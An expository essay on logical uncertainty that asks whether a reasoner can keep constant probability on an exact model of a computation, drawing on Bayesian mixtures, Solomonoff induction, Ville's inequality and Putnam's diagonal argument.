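# Logical uncertainty and the probability of an exact model of a computation

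## What it means to give an exact model of a computation constant probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Someone can understand every line of a program and still not know what it will print, because running it would take too long. To find out, they need to work out the consequences of the code, not learn more about the outside world. Mathematicians have the same kind of uncertainty about an unproved conjecture, as does anyone who guesses whether a large number is prime before checking for divisors.

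The study of logical uncertainty draws on probability theory, logic and the theory of computation. Researchers try to determine which probabilities are reasonable for claims whose truth or falsity already follows from facts the reasoner has. In one problem, a reasoner sees the outputs of a long computation one at a time, and some rule has reproduced every output so far. The rule may be an exact model of the computation, meaning that it gives the same output on every input, or it may fail on the next one. The question is whether the reasoner can, and should, keep the probability that the rule is exact above some fixed positive number, however many outputs arrive.

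### Savage's puzzle

The difficulty with applying probability to such questions is an old one. Leonard Savage was a founder of the theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as one person's degrees of belief and infers them from the bets that person would accept. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Savage pointed out that to comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. This is because the theory requires people to act on every logical implication of what they know, and the digits of π are among those implications.

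People give intermediate probabilities to mathematical facts they haven't worked out. Asked for the 10^100th digit of π, most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, as Yuan (2016) remarks in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. They would do so even though the digit isn't random and, when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that π is normal, meaning that every block of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. Number theorists make similar estimates. The prime number theorem suggests that a large number N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime before any test of divisibility, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

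Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, illustrate the complaint with a story. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson correctly answers a hard logic problem by noon. Experienced logicians need hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. Watson then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously, he may look at it. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth probability 1, including the solution, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer. The note then has no value to him, and he ought not to read it if doing so takes even a tiny effort. One can reply that a perfectly rational Watson would know the solution. Elga and Rayo answer that the actual Watson, with his actual abilities, is still being sensible in some sense when he looks, and that the standard theory has no way to express this.

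Simply assigning a probability of 1/10 also causes a problem. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives an argument that seems to make such probabilities absurd. Suppose the probability that the googolth (10^100th) digit of π is odd is 1/2. Either "odd" or "even" is false, and in logic a falsehood implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. The bettor then has half a chance of a billion, so the bet looks worth at least $500 million. The argument fails because deriving the billion dollars from the false answer requires a proof that the answer is false, and finding that proof means computing the digit. A reasoner who has not computed it has no grounds for treating the implication as known. The argument does show that one cannot assign the probability 1/2 while still assuming that the reasoner sees all logical consequences, so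 some other part of the theory must change.

### Why coherent probabilities leave no room

In ordinary uncertainty, more than one possibility is compatible with what a person knows. Someone who does not know whether it will rain tomorrow, for example, can divide belief between a wet day and a dry day. But only one value for the digit of π is possible, because the other nine contradict arithmetic.

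The standard formal condition on probabilities over mathematical sentences makes this precise. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state it for a theory T strong enough to talk about programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent if it meets two conditions:

- If T proves a sentence, P gives that sentence probability 1.
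- If T proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that at least one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose a program f halts on input n and prints 7. The record of the run is a finite list of checkable arithmetical steps, which written out in full is a proof in Peano arithmetic that f(n) = 7. A coherent P therefore assigns probability 1 to "f(n) = 7" and probability 0 to "f(n) = 3", which contradicts it. This holds even if the run would take longer than the age of the universe, because the program still has an execution record. Coherence thus assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. No actual machine can be coherent in this sense, because no algorithm can compute a coherent P.

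The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent P is always equivalent to a weighted mixture of complete, consistent extensions of the theory, so P can still give intermediate probabilities to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. If a rule m and a program f both always halt, the claim that they agree on every input is a Π1 sentence. A Π1 sentence is a claim that a checkable property holds for every number, so one counterexample refutes it. If the claim about m and f is false, arithmetic proves it false and a coherent P gives it probability 0. If it is true but arithmetic cannot prove it, a coherent P may give it any probability. A logically omniscient reasoner could therefore be certain of every individual output of f, including the next one, and still be unsure of the rule behind them.

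A natural weaker requirement is coherence in the limit. Abram Demski proposed in 2012 to study algorithms that revise their probabilities as they run and converge to coherent ones. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not constrain the probabilities before the limit. An algorithm could give "the digit is 3" a probability of 0.99 for a million years, without any grounds, then find the proof that the digit is 7 and drop to 0. Its probabilities would still be coherent in the limit. Even if the algorithm must be certain at stage n about all theorems with proofs of length n or less, it can assign arbitrary probabilities to everything with a longer proof. Neither requirement constrains the beliefs a reasoner has before it can run the computation, which are the interesting ones.

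### Early ways of relaxing the requirement

Philosophers and statisticians were looking for a standard weaker than coherence long before this. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thinking alone. His example was a chess program. The rules and the position already determine the result of best play, but the program will reasonably revise its estimate of that result when it looks a few moves further ahead, even though it has learned no new fact about the game.

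Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) redefined possibility so that a proposition remains possible for a person until that person knows it to be false. People can know some premises without knowing what follows from them, so Savage's bettor, who does not know that the digit is not a 3, may still treat 3 as possible. Gaifman's 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources assigns probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, those the reasoner is actually considering, and requires those probabilities to respect only the logical relations that hold within that set.

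*What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, 2012) sorts the possible replies to Savage by the assumption each gives up. One reply, which Gaifman's proposal follows, shrinks the domain by dropping the rule that anyone who has probabilities for some sentences must have them for every logical combination of those sentences. Another gives up the principle of total evidence, which says that people should use everything they know. Good had imagined a "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only part. If the assistant tells a bettor only that a wager concerns some digit, the bettor can price it at 1/10 and stay coherent, but only by deliberately ignoring that the digit belongs to π.

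Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane preferred to give up coherence and measure how incoherent a person is, a proposal they returned to in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). The measure comes from a game devised by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, in which a person names a price for each bet and an opponent chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Someone who sells a ticket for ten cents when it is bound to pay a dollar is certain to lose ninety cents. A rate of incoherence compares the certain loss with the size of the stakes, so people can be more or less incoherent. The three offer this rate as a guide for someone who is unsure about logic or mathematics.

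Why not keep a modest part of coherence, and require a reasoner to respect only the obvious entailments? Elga and Rayo show that no such halfway house exists for a single set of probabilities. Say that a reasoner respects an entailment from A to B when it gives B at least as much probability as A. Take a chain of sentences A1, A2, ..., An in which each obviously entails the next. A reasoner who respects every link has

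P(A1) ≤ P(A2) ≤ ... ≤ P(An),

and so respects the entailment from A1 to An as well, however far from obvious it is. A run of a program is just such a chain. Let A1 describe the starting state, which the reasoner knows, and let each later sentence describe the state one step on. Certainty about the start then passes down the chain to the output, and the reasoner who wanted only to be competent about single steps ends up certain of the 10^100th digit of π.

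The argument does not apply to a restricted domain such as Gaifman's if the domain leaves out the intermediate steps. Elga and Rayo avoid the argument by giving one person several coherent probability functions, where the circumstances determine which one guides a choice. For example, a person who can spell "dreamt" may still fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt".

Under all these proposals, assigning a probability of 1/10 to a digit is permissible, or at least excusable. They give much less guidance on how beliefs should change as outputs accumulate. After a thousand outputs have agreed with a simple rule, for example, Hacking's reasoner may think the rule nearly certain or almost certainly false, as long as nothing it knows rules that out.

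### The question

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave an example of such movement in a comment under Yuan's essay. You have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, your formula gives the right area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula would produce it. If you had put the probability that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test at 0.1, Bayes' rule raises your confidence to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. An exact model raises the question of what happens to such a probability when the agreements never stop.

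Let f be a computation with outputs f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and let m be a program that serves as a candidate model. The hypothesis at issue, H, is

m(n) = f(n) for all n.

Write P_n(H) for the probability that the reasoner gives H after seeing the first n outputs, and after whatever thinking it has done by then. The reasoner gives m constant probability if there is a number ε > 0 such that P_n(H) ≥ ε for every n. It gives m vanishing probability if P_n(H) tends to zero. A probability of one in a million that never sinks any lower is constant. A probability of 1/n is positive at every stage and vanishes all the same. (There are also reasoners whose probability dips ever closer to zero and keeps recovering, and they do neither.)

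The bound ε may depend on f and m, but not on n. It has to depend on m because, at every stage, many rules fit the outputs so far but disagree later. At most one of them can be exact, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. A bound of 0.01 for every rule would allow at most a hundred such rules. One way to get different bounds for different rules is to use a prior that gives every program some initial weight, as Solomonoff's universal prior does.

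A reasoner can become ever more confident that the next output will match H while always giving H itself probability zero. This happens under Laplace's rule of succession, a classical method for learning from repeated trials. After n matches in a row, the rule gives one more match a probability of (n+1)/(n+2), which is 0.99 after 98 matches. But it gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+k+1) that the next k outputs will all match. After those 98 matches, this probability is 1/2 for k = 99, and it goes to zero as k grows. H requires every future output to match, so its probability is zero however many matches the reasoner has seen.

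### The name of a model and the string it outputs

The probability of a model under its name is the probability of the claim that program m agrees with program f. This has little to do with the probability of a particular string of outputs, written out digit by digit, though the two are also easy to confuse.

Take a program p that prints n bits and then stops, and call its output x. The reasoner is certain that x is the output of p, because that is what x means. If it has no idea how p behaves, it may still give each of the 2^n possible strings a probability of 2^-n. The two beliefs do not conflict. The same can happen when a model is not exact by definition. John Machin's formula for π, published in 1706, is very different from the one the Chudnovsky brothers published in the 1980s. Someone who has followed the proofs of both can give a probability close to 1 to the claim that programs built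 on the two formulas print the same digits forever, which would make each program an exact model of the other. For a block of a million digits far beyond the reach of any computer, the same person will still give every candidate string a probability of about 10^-1000000.

Hence a tiny probability for each string is no evidence that the model's probability must vanish. Running the model connects the two probabilities. If the reasoner gives H a probability of at least ε, and has run m and found that its first n outputs form the string s, then it ought to give probability at least ε to the claim that f's first n outputs are s. For large n, that is far more than 2^-n. If m takes too much computation to run, the reasoner can't use H to predict f's outputs, however sure it is of H.

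### Three test computations

Three examples make it possible to compare the different answers to the question on the same ground.

The Goldbach checker takes a number n, starting from n = 2, and outputs 1 if 2n is a sum of two primes and 0 if it is not. Its first outputs are all 1, since 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 5 + 5. The candidate model is "always 1", one of the simplest possible programs. The hypothesis that this model is exact is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is a Π1 sentence. A single 0 would refute it, but no finite number of 1s would prove it. The reasoner can run the model and, for numbers of moderate size, the checker, but is uncertain whether the two agree for every n.

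The problem is different for the program that takes n and outputs the nth decimal digit of π. The cases of interest are positions too remote for anyone to compute, such as the 10^100th and beyond. Any other correct program for π is an exact model, and we may even have a proof that it is, but it is no more useful at those positions than the original. A reasoner can only use the estimate that each possible digit has probability 1/10, which is not an exact model.

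The contrary program works against one particular reasoner, whose code it contains. This requires the reasoner's predictions to be computable. On input n, the program calculates the probability that the reasoner, having seen the first n − 1 outputs, assigns to the next output being 1. If that probability is 1/2 or more, the program outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. The reasoner therefore never assigns more than 1/2 to the output that occurs, which is the starting point of the proof that no computable reasoner can succeed with every computation. Yet the program is an ordinary one, not much longer than the reasoner's code, and it has at least one exact model, since it is an exact model of itself. The reasoner may even have the model's code and be certain that the model, identified by that code, is exact. It still cannot use that certainty to predict correctly, because it would have to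 finish its own prediction before it could finish running the model, and the output would then be the opposite of that prediction.

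## The Bayesian case: an exact model that starts with weight never loses it

A reasoner can keep the probability of an exact model above a fixed number by giving the model some positive probability before any outputs arrive and then updating by Bayes' rule. The proof takes a few lines. Most of the disagreement is about whether a real reasoner can do both.

### Why the weight cannot fall

Suppose the reasoner has a list of candidate models, finite or infinite, and gives each one a prior weight, which is its probability before any outputs arrive. The weights add up to no more than 1. Some models predict every output with certainty, while others, such as a fair coin, only give probabilities. Let x be the string of outputs so far, and let P_i(x) be the probability that model i gives to x. The reasoner's own probability for x is the weighted average of these, which statisticians call a mixture:

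q(x) = w_1 P_1(x) + w_2 P_2(x) + ...

By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of model i, meaning its probability once the reasoner has seen x, is w_i P_i(x) / q(x).

Now let m be a deterministic exact model with prior weight w. It predicted every output correctly, so it gives x probability 1, and its posterior weight is

w / q(x).

Since q(x) is a probability, it is at most 1, so the posterior weight of m is always at least the constant w. A longer string is never more probable than its own beginning, so as x grows, q(x) never rises and the posterior weight never falls.

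For example, suppose m is the rule "always 1" and starts with a weight of 2^-20, about one in a million, and a fair-coin model has the rest. Each 1 in the data halves the probability of the data under the coin model, while the probability under m stays at 1. The two models have almost equal weight after 20 ones, and m has 99.9% of the weight after 30. An exact model's posterior need not approach 1 if the list contains other exact models. Two programs for π, one using Machin's formula and the other the Chudnovskys', produce the same digits, so the ratio of their weights always stays the same as in the prior.

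The same formula limits how badly the reasoner can predict, as measured by log loss. Log loss is the sum of log2(1/p) over the outputs, where p is the probability the reasoner gave to each output that occurred. An output given probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one given probability 1/4 adds two. The product of these probabilities is q(x), so the total loss L is log2(1/q(x)), and the posterior weight of m is w × 2^L. Each bit of loss therefore doubles the weight of m. Since that weight can't exceed 1, the total loss can't exceed log2(1/w).

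With w = 2^-20, the reasoner loses at most 20 bits over the infinite run. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual output a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times. It can give the actual output a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state a similar bound, that the probabilities given to wrong outputs add up to at most ln(1/w), or about 13.9 in this example. Their proofs use dominance, the property that q(x) is at least w times the probability the model gives to x, for every string x.

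The bound does not determine when the losses occur. A rival model may agree with m for a billion outputs and then differ. But the reasoner can calculate its maximum remaining loss if m is exact, which is log2 of one over m's current weight. Once m has half the weight, the reasoner can lose at most one more bit.

### When the true model only gives probabilities

A model that gives probabilities can lose weight even if it is true. If a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, the weight of a model on which it always lands heads grows by a factor of 1,024 relative to the weight of the true model.

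There is a limit to how much harm such bad luck is likely to do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive it while designing a safeguard that would block an AI system's risky actions. They consider W, the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, which is large when the weight is small. Suppose the next output is a, to which the true model gave probability P(a) and the mixture gave q(a). Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by P(a)/q(a), and so it multiplies W by q(a)/P(a). Under the true model, a occurs with probability P(a), so the expected value of that factor is the sum, over the possible outputs, of

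P(a) × q(a)/P(a) = q(a),

and this sum is at most 1. On average, then, W does not rise.

A quantity like this is a supermartingale, meaning that whatever has happened so far, its expected next value is no higher than its present one. A gambler's money in a casino behaves this way if no game favours the gambler. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if a supermartingale never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment fixed in advance, and Ville's inequality strengthens it to cover every moment at once, as *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) explains.

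Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and selling it if the price rose that much.

W starts at 1/w. The true model's weight falls to δw only if W reaches 1/δ times its starting value, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of this to at most δ. A true model that starts at 2^-20 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never falling below a hundredth of that. Statisticians use the same relation to build confidence sequences, which are ranges of values that they can check after every observation, not just at the end. The proof in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies Ville's inequality to the prior weight of the true value divided by its posterior weight.

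The limit can't be improved much in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two models that disagree only about the first output. The true model assigns probability δ to a 1, the rival assigns it probability 1, and both predict fair coin flips after that. If δ = 0.1 and the true model has a prior weight of 0.01, then with probability 0.1 the first output is a 1 and the true model's weight drops to about 0.001. No later output can restore it. More generally, Ville's inequality is "quite tight" in practice, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022).

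This part of the theory fits computations less well, because the "probability at most δ" is a probability under the true model. The digits of π are fixed, so no chance process produces them, and it's unclear what it would mean for the 1/10 estimate to be their true model. Dominance still applies, since it holds for every string. If the 1/10 estimate has weight 2^-20, the reasoner's log loss on the digits of π is at most 20 bits more than the estimate's loss, which is 3.32 bits per digit. That limits how badly the reasoner predicts, but the estimate's weight can still vanish if another model predicts the digits better.

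### A weight for every program

All of this assumes the exact model is on the list. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a list of every program. His weighting, the universal prior, gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^-k.

Rathmanner and Hutter show how these weights come out of treating all programs alike. Fix a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and suppose that some program of exactly l bits produces the outputs. There are 2^l strings of that length, so give each one a weight of 2^-l. If a program needs only the first k bits, the machine ignores the rest, and 2^(l−k) of the strings amount to the same program. Together they have a weight of 2^(l−k) × 2^-l = 2^-k, whatever l was. This is also the probability of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. (The weights add up to no more than 1 as long as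 no program is the beginning of another.)

*The Miraculous Universal Distribution* (Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi, 1997) describes the result as a combination of three old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that is consistent with the facts. William of Ockham is credited with advising people to prefer the simplest. Bayes' rule lets a reasoner do both by keeping all the explanations and weighting them. In the paper's example, a hypothesis whose shortest description is 100 bits long gets a prior probability of about 8 × 10^-31, and one that needs 200 bits gets about 6 × 10^-61, so the first starts out about 10^30 times more likely.

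Under the universal prior, the loss bound for a computation is about the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces its outputs. The bound can be small even when the outputs look random to a person. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of every 74th binary digit of π, which the universal mixture would eventually predict almost perfectly because a short program generates the sequence.

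### Why a weight of zero counts as an error

Laplace's rule of succession gives an endless run of matches probability zero because of its prior. The rule treats the outputs as draws from an urn with an unknown proportion of matches, and it spreads probability evenly over all proportions from 0 to 1. Any single proportion, including exactly 1, has a weight of zero. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so that weight stays at zero whatever the evidence.

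Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of Solomonoff's method, calls this the zero prior problem. His example in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) is the hypothesis that all ravens are black, whose probability stays at zero no matter how many black ravens are observed. His earlier paper *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) lists the ability to confirm such hypotheses among the advantages of Solomonoff's prior. A reasoner can also keep Laplace's urn and avoid the problem by giving the proportion 1 a positive prior probability.

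Laplace's rule gives zero weight to "always matches", and its log loss on an unbroken run of n matches is log2(n+1) bits, which grows without limit. A mixture that gives "always matches" a weight of 2^-20 never loses more than 20 bits on such a run, but Laplace's rule needs more than a million matches to lose that much. A reasoner who expects to see a few thousand outputs therefore has little practical reason to avoid the zero weight. The case against it is stronger when the question is whether the model holds for every n, because zero is then the wrong answer if the model is exact.

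Bayesian statisticians have a maxim against such zeros. Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or logically true. But whether a program gives a certain output is a matter of logic, so this exception, taken literally, covers the very claims that the reasoner is unsure about. To be useful under logical uncertainty, the rule has to require a nonzero probability for every model that the reasoner has not yet refuted.

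Game theorists call a similar condition a grain of truth. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely, start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs give positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict one another's moves accurately. If each also plays a best reply to those beliefs, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. A player who gives zero weight to an opponent's actual strategy has no such guarantee. The condition can be hard to meet because the opponent's strategy is itself a reply to beliefs and may be more complicated than any strategy the player considers.

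Bayesian updating on the outputs can't push an exact model's positive weight towards zero while the model keeps matching them. If a reasoner's probability for the model sinks towards zero, the reasoner has either altered its prior or used information besides the outputs. Most Bayesians would call altering the prior a mistake, but using other information may be sensible, for instance if the reasoner has studied the code and found a reason to expect the model to fail.

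### How small the constant can be

The universal prior gives a program of only 125 bytes (1,000 bits) a weight of about 10^-301. It seems odd to say that a reasoner takes a model with that weight seriously, or that keeping its probability above 10^-301 is an achievement.

The usual reply is that only the logarithm of the weight matters. However long the reasoner keeps predicting, it loses at most 1,000 bits in total, and it gives the actual output a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. If the model's rivals do no better than coin flips, the model will have about half the total weight after 1,000 binary outputs.

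The reasoner may also incur most of the loss early. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a computation that repeatedly prints the same image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on future errors is initially on the order of a million. After one full image, the only thing left to learn is that the image repeats, so the bound falls to a small constant.

The reply is right about the total, but the constant still isn't a useful degree of trust. Suppose a 200-bit program agrees with the 1,000-bit exact model for the first billion outputs. Over those outputs, the shorter program has 2^800 times as much weight as the exact model. When the two disagree, the reasoner can be almost certain of the wrong output and lose about 800 bits at once. Some writers fear that programs in the mixture could err exactly where an error would do the most harm.

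The size of the constant also depends on the choice of universal machine. If running one machine's programs on another takes a 300-bit interpreter, switching machines can divide a model's weight by as much as 2^300. For any string, there is a machine on which a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that one should use a "natural" machine without built-in biases, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. They argue that the choice matters only for short sequences, and that giving the reasoner plenty of background knowledge first reduces the problem. This is reasonable for long-run predictions, but whether the probability of m is at least w still depends partly on the programming language.

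### An uncomputable prior

No algorithm can compute the universal mixture. To find its exact probability for a string, we would need to know which programs ever print that string, and no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far eventually will. We can approximate the probability from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but we can't know how close the approximation is.

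Solomonoff said that the method could serve as a "gold standard" despite this. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with perfect chess. Searching every line of play to the end would give the best move. No computer will ever do this, but chess programs play very well by approximating it. Rathmanner and Hutter also describe several approximations to Solomonoff's method. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed one that penalises a program for the logarithm of its running time as well as for its length. Another, context tree weighting, computes an exact mixture of all models of a certain kind that predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. It does this quickly, even though there are enormously many such models.

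The chess comparison is inexact because a full search of chess would eventually end, while computing the universal mixture would not. Rathmanner and Hutter think this difference hardly matters in practice, since nobody can carry out either computation. It matters more for what a reasoner can do in principle.

The lower bound doesn't depend on the universal prior, which is uncomputable. The proof works just as well for a list of ten models with weights chosen by hand. A reasoner with a short computable list can meet the theorem's requirements as long as the list includes an exact model. But many exact models won't be on the list, and no computable mixture can include one for every computation.

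### Knowing what each model predicts

To divide w by q(x), the reasoner has to know that m's predictions match x and how probable every other model on the list makes x. The update therefore assumes that the reasoner has already run all the models. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that a fully Bayesian system would require "perfect logical updating" and call it an ideal to strive for. Bengio and colleagues list estimating posteriors efficiently as an open problem. They suggest training a neural network to do it, and ask how to correct for the network's errors. Correcting them is especially important here because an estimate accurate to one part in a billion can't distinguish a weight of 10^-301 from zero.

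Logical uncertainty raises a more basic problem than the amount of work. The reasoner has the code of the computation f, so it could put f on its list of programs. If it can run every program on the list as far as it likes, it can run f and read off the answer. The Bayesian argument avoids this by treating f as a black box whose outputs are evidence about an unknown source. The reasoner is then like the client of Good's Statistician's Stooge, who stays coherent by not being told which number the digit comes from. The reasoner is sure what every model predicts and unsure only which model produces the outputs. This is ordinary uncertainty about the world, which the theorem handles well.

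A Bayesian can reply that many useful models take little compute to run, even when f takes a lot. A reasoner can put "always 1" and a few hundred other quick rules on its list, check them against every output as it arrives, and get the full benefit of both bounds. This doesn't help with a model that takes too much compute to run.

### The three test computations

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the rule "always 1" is an exact model of the Goldbach checker. The rule has a short program and takes almost no time to run, so it starts with substantial weight, and it keeps at least that weight as long as no counterexample appears. Under the universal prior, the probability that every output is 1 also tends to 1 if the conjecture is true. The rivals that print 1 until some number N and then print 0 have a finite total weight, and each new output refutes one of them, so the weight of those that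 remain tends to zero. It shrinks very slowly, because some enormous values of N, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions.

Rathmanner and Hutter work out that the probability of a 0 after n ones is roughly 2^-K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. A counterexample is therefore a little more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny. Confidence that the pattern will continue comes from the outputs alone, so it would be the same for any other program with the same record of ones, whether or not there was a mathematical reason for the pattern.

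The answer for π is much less useful. Any correct program for the digits keeps its weight. Suppose one such program is 1,000 bits long, so it starts with a weight of about 2^-1000. The estimate of 1/10 for each digit starts with a weight of one half. Each digit multiplies the program's weight relative to the estimate's by ten, so the program overtakes the estimate after about 300 digits, and the estimate's weight then falls toward zero. An ideal Bayesian who can run every model therefore ends up nearly certain of the 10^100th digit. A real reasoner can become just as confident in the program, but it can't run the program as far as that digit, so it still gives each possible value a probability of 1/10.

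The contrary program can't be used against Solomonoff's mixture, because it would have to compute the mixture's predictions and no program can. But every computable Bayesian reasoner has a contrary program, including those that use approximations to Solomonoff's method. If such a reasoner gave its contrary program a weight of 2^-20, it could assign a probability of one half or less to the actual output at most 20 times, but it does this at every step. Any positive weight would set a similar limit, so the program's weight must have been zero from the start.

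## The impossibility case: no computable reasoner can do this for every computation

The contrary program comes from an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. He was arguing against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine, and argued that no machine can learn every pattern that a machine can produce.

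### Putnam's argument, step by step

Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) describes the two conditions that Putnam placed on such a formula. First, if the observations follow a pattern that some program can generate, then from some point on the formula must give each next observation a probability above 1/2. Second, the formula must be computable.

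The contrary program shows that no formula meets both conditions. It always prints an output to which the reasoner gave a probability of at most 1/2. The reasoner's probability for the first n outputs together is the product of these probabilities, so

q(x) ≤ 2^-n.

Suppose the reasoner started with a weight of 2^-20 on an exact model of the program. By dominance, q(x) can never fall below 2^-20. The contradiction first appears at the 21st output, when q(x) would have to be both at most 2^-21 and at least 2^-20. A smaller weight only delays the contradiction. With a weight of 2^-1000, it appears at output 1,001.

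For some reasoners, an algorithm can compute the probabilities only to a chosen precision, so the program may be unable to tell whether a value is exactly 1/2. But it can always find an output whose probability is below 0.51. With a weight of 2^-20, the contradiction still comes at the 21st output.

The argument concerns only weight that affects predictions, so a reasoner can still be certain that the program is an exact model of itself.

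### Two ways of resisting the argument

Carnap answered that an inductive logic doesn't have to learn every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a sequence in which exactly the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law. He wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it, regardless of where they come in the sequence. Putnam thought scientists could discover the prime-number pattern, so an adequate account of their methods had to allow for it.

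Putnam seems right about the primes, but Carnap's reply has some force against the contrary program. A reasoner that only has to learn a limited class of patterns may be able to put all of them on a computable list. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it only excludes a list that covers every pattern.

Putnam also thought that another method could succeed where Carnap's formula failed. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each stage they accept the earliest proposal that is consistent with the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists eventually accept it and never give it up, since only finitely many false ones come before it. Sterkenburg argues that this method has no advantage over the Bayesian approach. If an algorithm makes the proposals, then the algorithm and the acceptance rule together form a computable predictor, which has its own contrary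 program. If the proposals come from outside, a Bayesian could use them too, for instance by reserving some weight for new models.

### Why incomputable predictors don't help

Solomonoff's universal mixture meets Putnam's first condition but not the second. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) asks whether a weaker version of the second condition would be compatible with the first.

He also considers a more modest aim than learning every pattern, which is to predict any sequence nearly as well as any algorithm does. A predictor could meet this aim even if it failed on sequences that no algorithm can compute, and we can't rule out that nature produces some. A mixture of all computable predictors meets it, because the mixture dominates each of them. But the mixture isn't computable, so no one could use it.

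Levin's version of Solomonoff's theory widens the class to include every distribution whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, even if the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to less than one. This wider class does contain a mixture that dominates all its members, including itself, so Levin's version seems to avoid the diagonal argument.

Predictions are a problem because they are ratios. To predict the next output, the reasoner divides the probability of the longer string by the probability of the string so far. Approximating both numbers from below doesn't approximate the ratio from below, since a rise in the denominator lowers the ratio. Sterkenburg proves that no approximation from below exists for the mixture's predictions. If one existed, a program could print 1s while improving its approximations, until it found a point at which the predicted probability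 of another 1 was more than 1/2. It would print a 0 there, then repeat the process forever. Each run of 1s would end, because the mixture learns every computable sequence. But the mixture would give each 0 a probability below 1/2 and lose more than a bit each time. Its total loss on a computable sequence would then be infinite, which dominance rules out.

The predictions are only limit-computable: an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but it never indicates how close they are. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as methods does not yield a best one, because Putnam's original proof applies again, with a contrary program that can consult a solution to the halting problem. Sterkenburg shows that moving to even less computable predictors never helps.

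He also points out that a reasoner using a limit-computable method has to stop approximating at some point and make a prediction. If it has a computable rule for when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which has a contrary program like any other. If it has no such rule, it's hard to see how anyone could follow the method.

### What a reasoner can cover in limited time

A contrary program has to run the reasoner, so it takes at least as much computation as the reasoner does. A positive result may still be possible for computations that take less work than running the reasoner.

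Suppose we want to cover every program that can print its first n outputs within n^3 steps. The reasoner lists all programs, gives the ith one a weight of 2^-i, and starts running it after i outputs have arrived. Until then, and whenever the program exceeds its time limit, the reasoner assigns the program's share of the weight to a fair-coin prediction. By output n, the reasoner is running n programs for up to n^3 steps each, which takes about n^4 steps plus some overhead. The delay in starting program i reduces its weight by a factor of at most 2^i. If program i is an exact model and stays within the limit, its weight therefore never falls below 2^-2i, a tiny constant.

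The contrary program for this reasoner makes the same calculations and compares each probability with 1/2, so it also needs about n^4 steps. A reasoner that can run for more steps could include that program, but its own contrary program would need more steps too. A reasoner can thus keep constant weight on every computation that needs sufficiently fewer steps than it does, but not on every computation that needs about as many.

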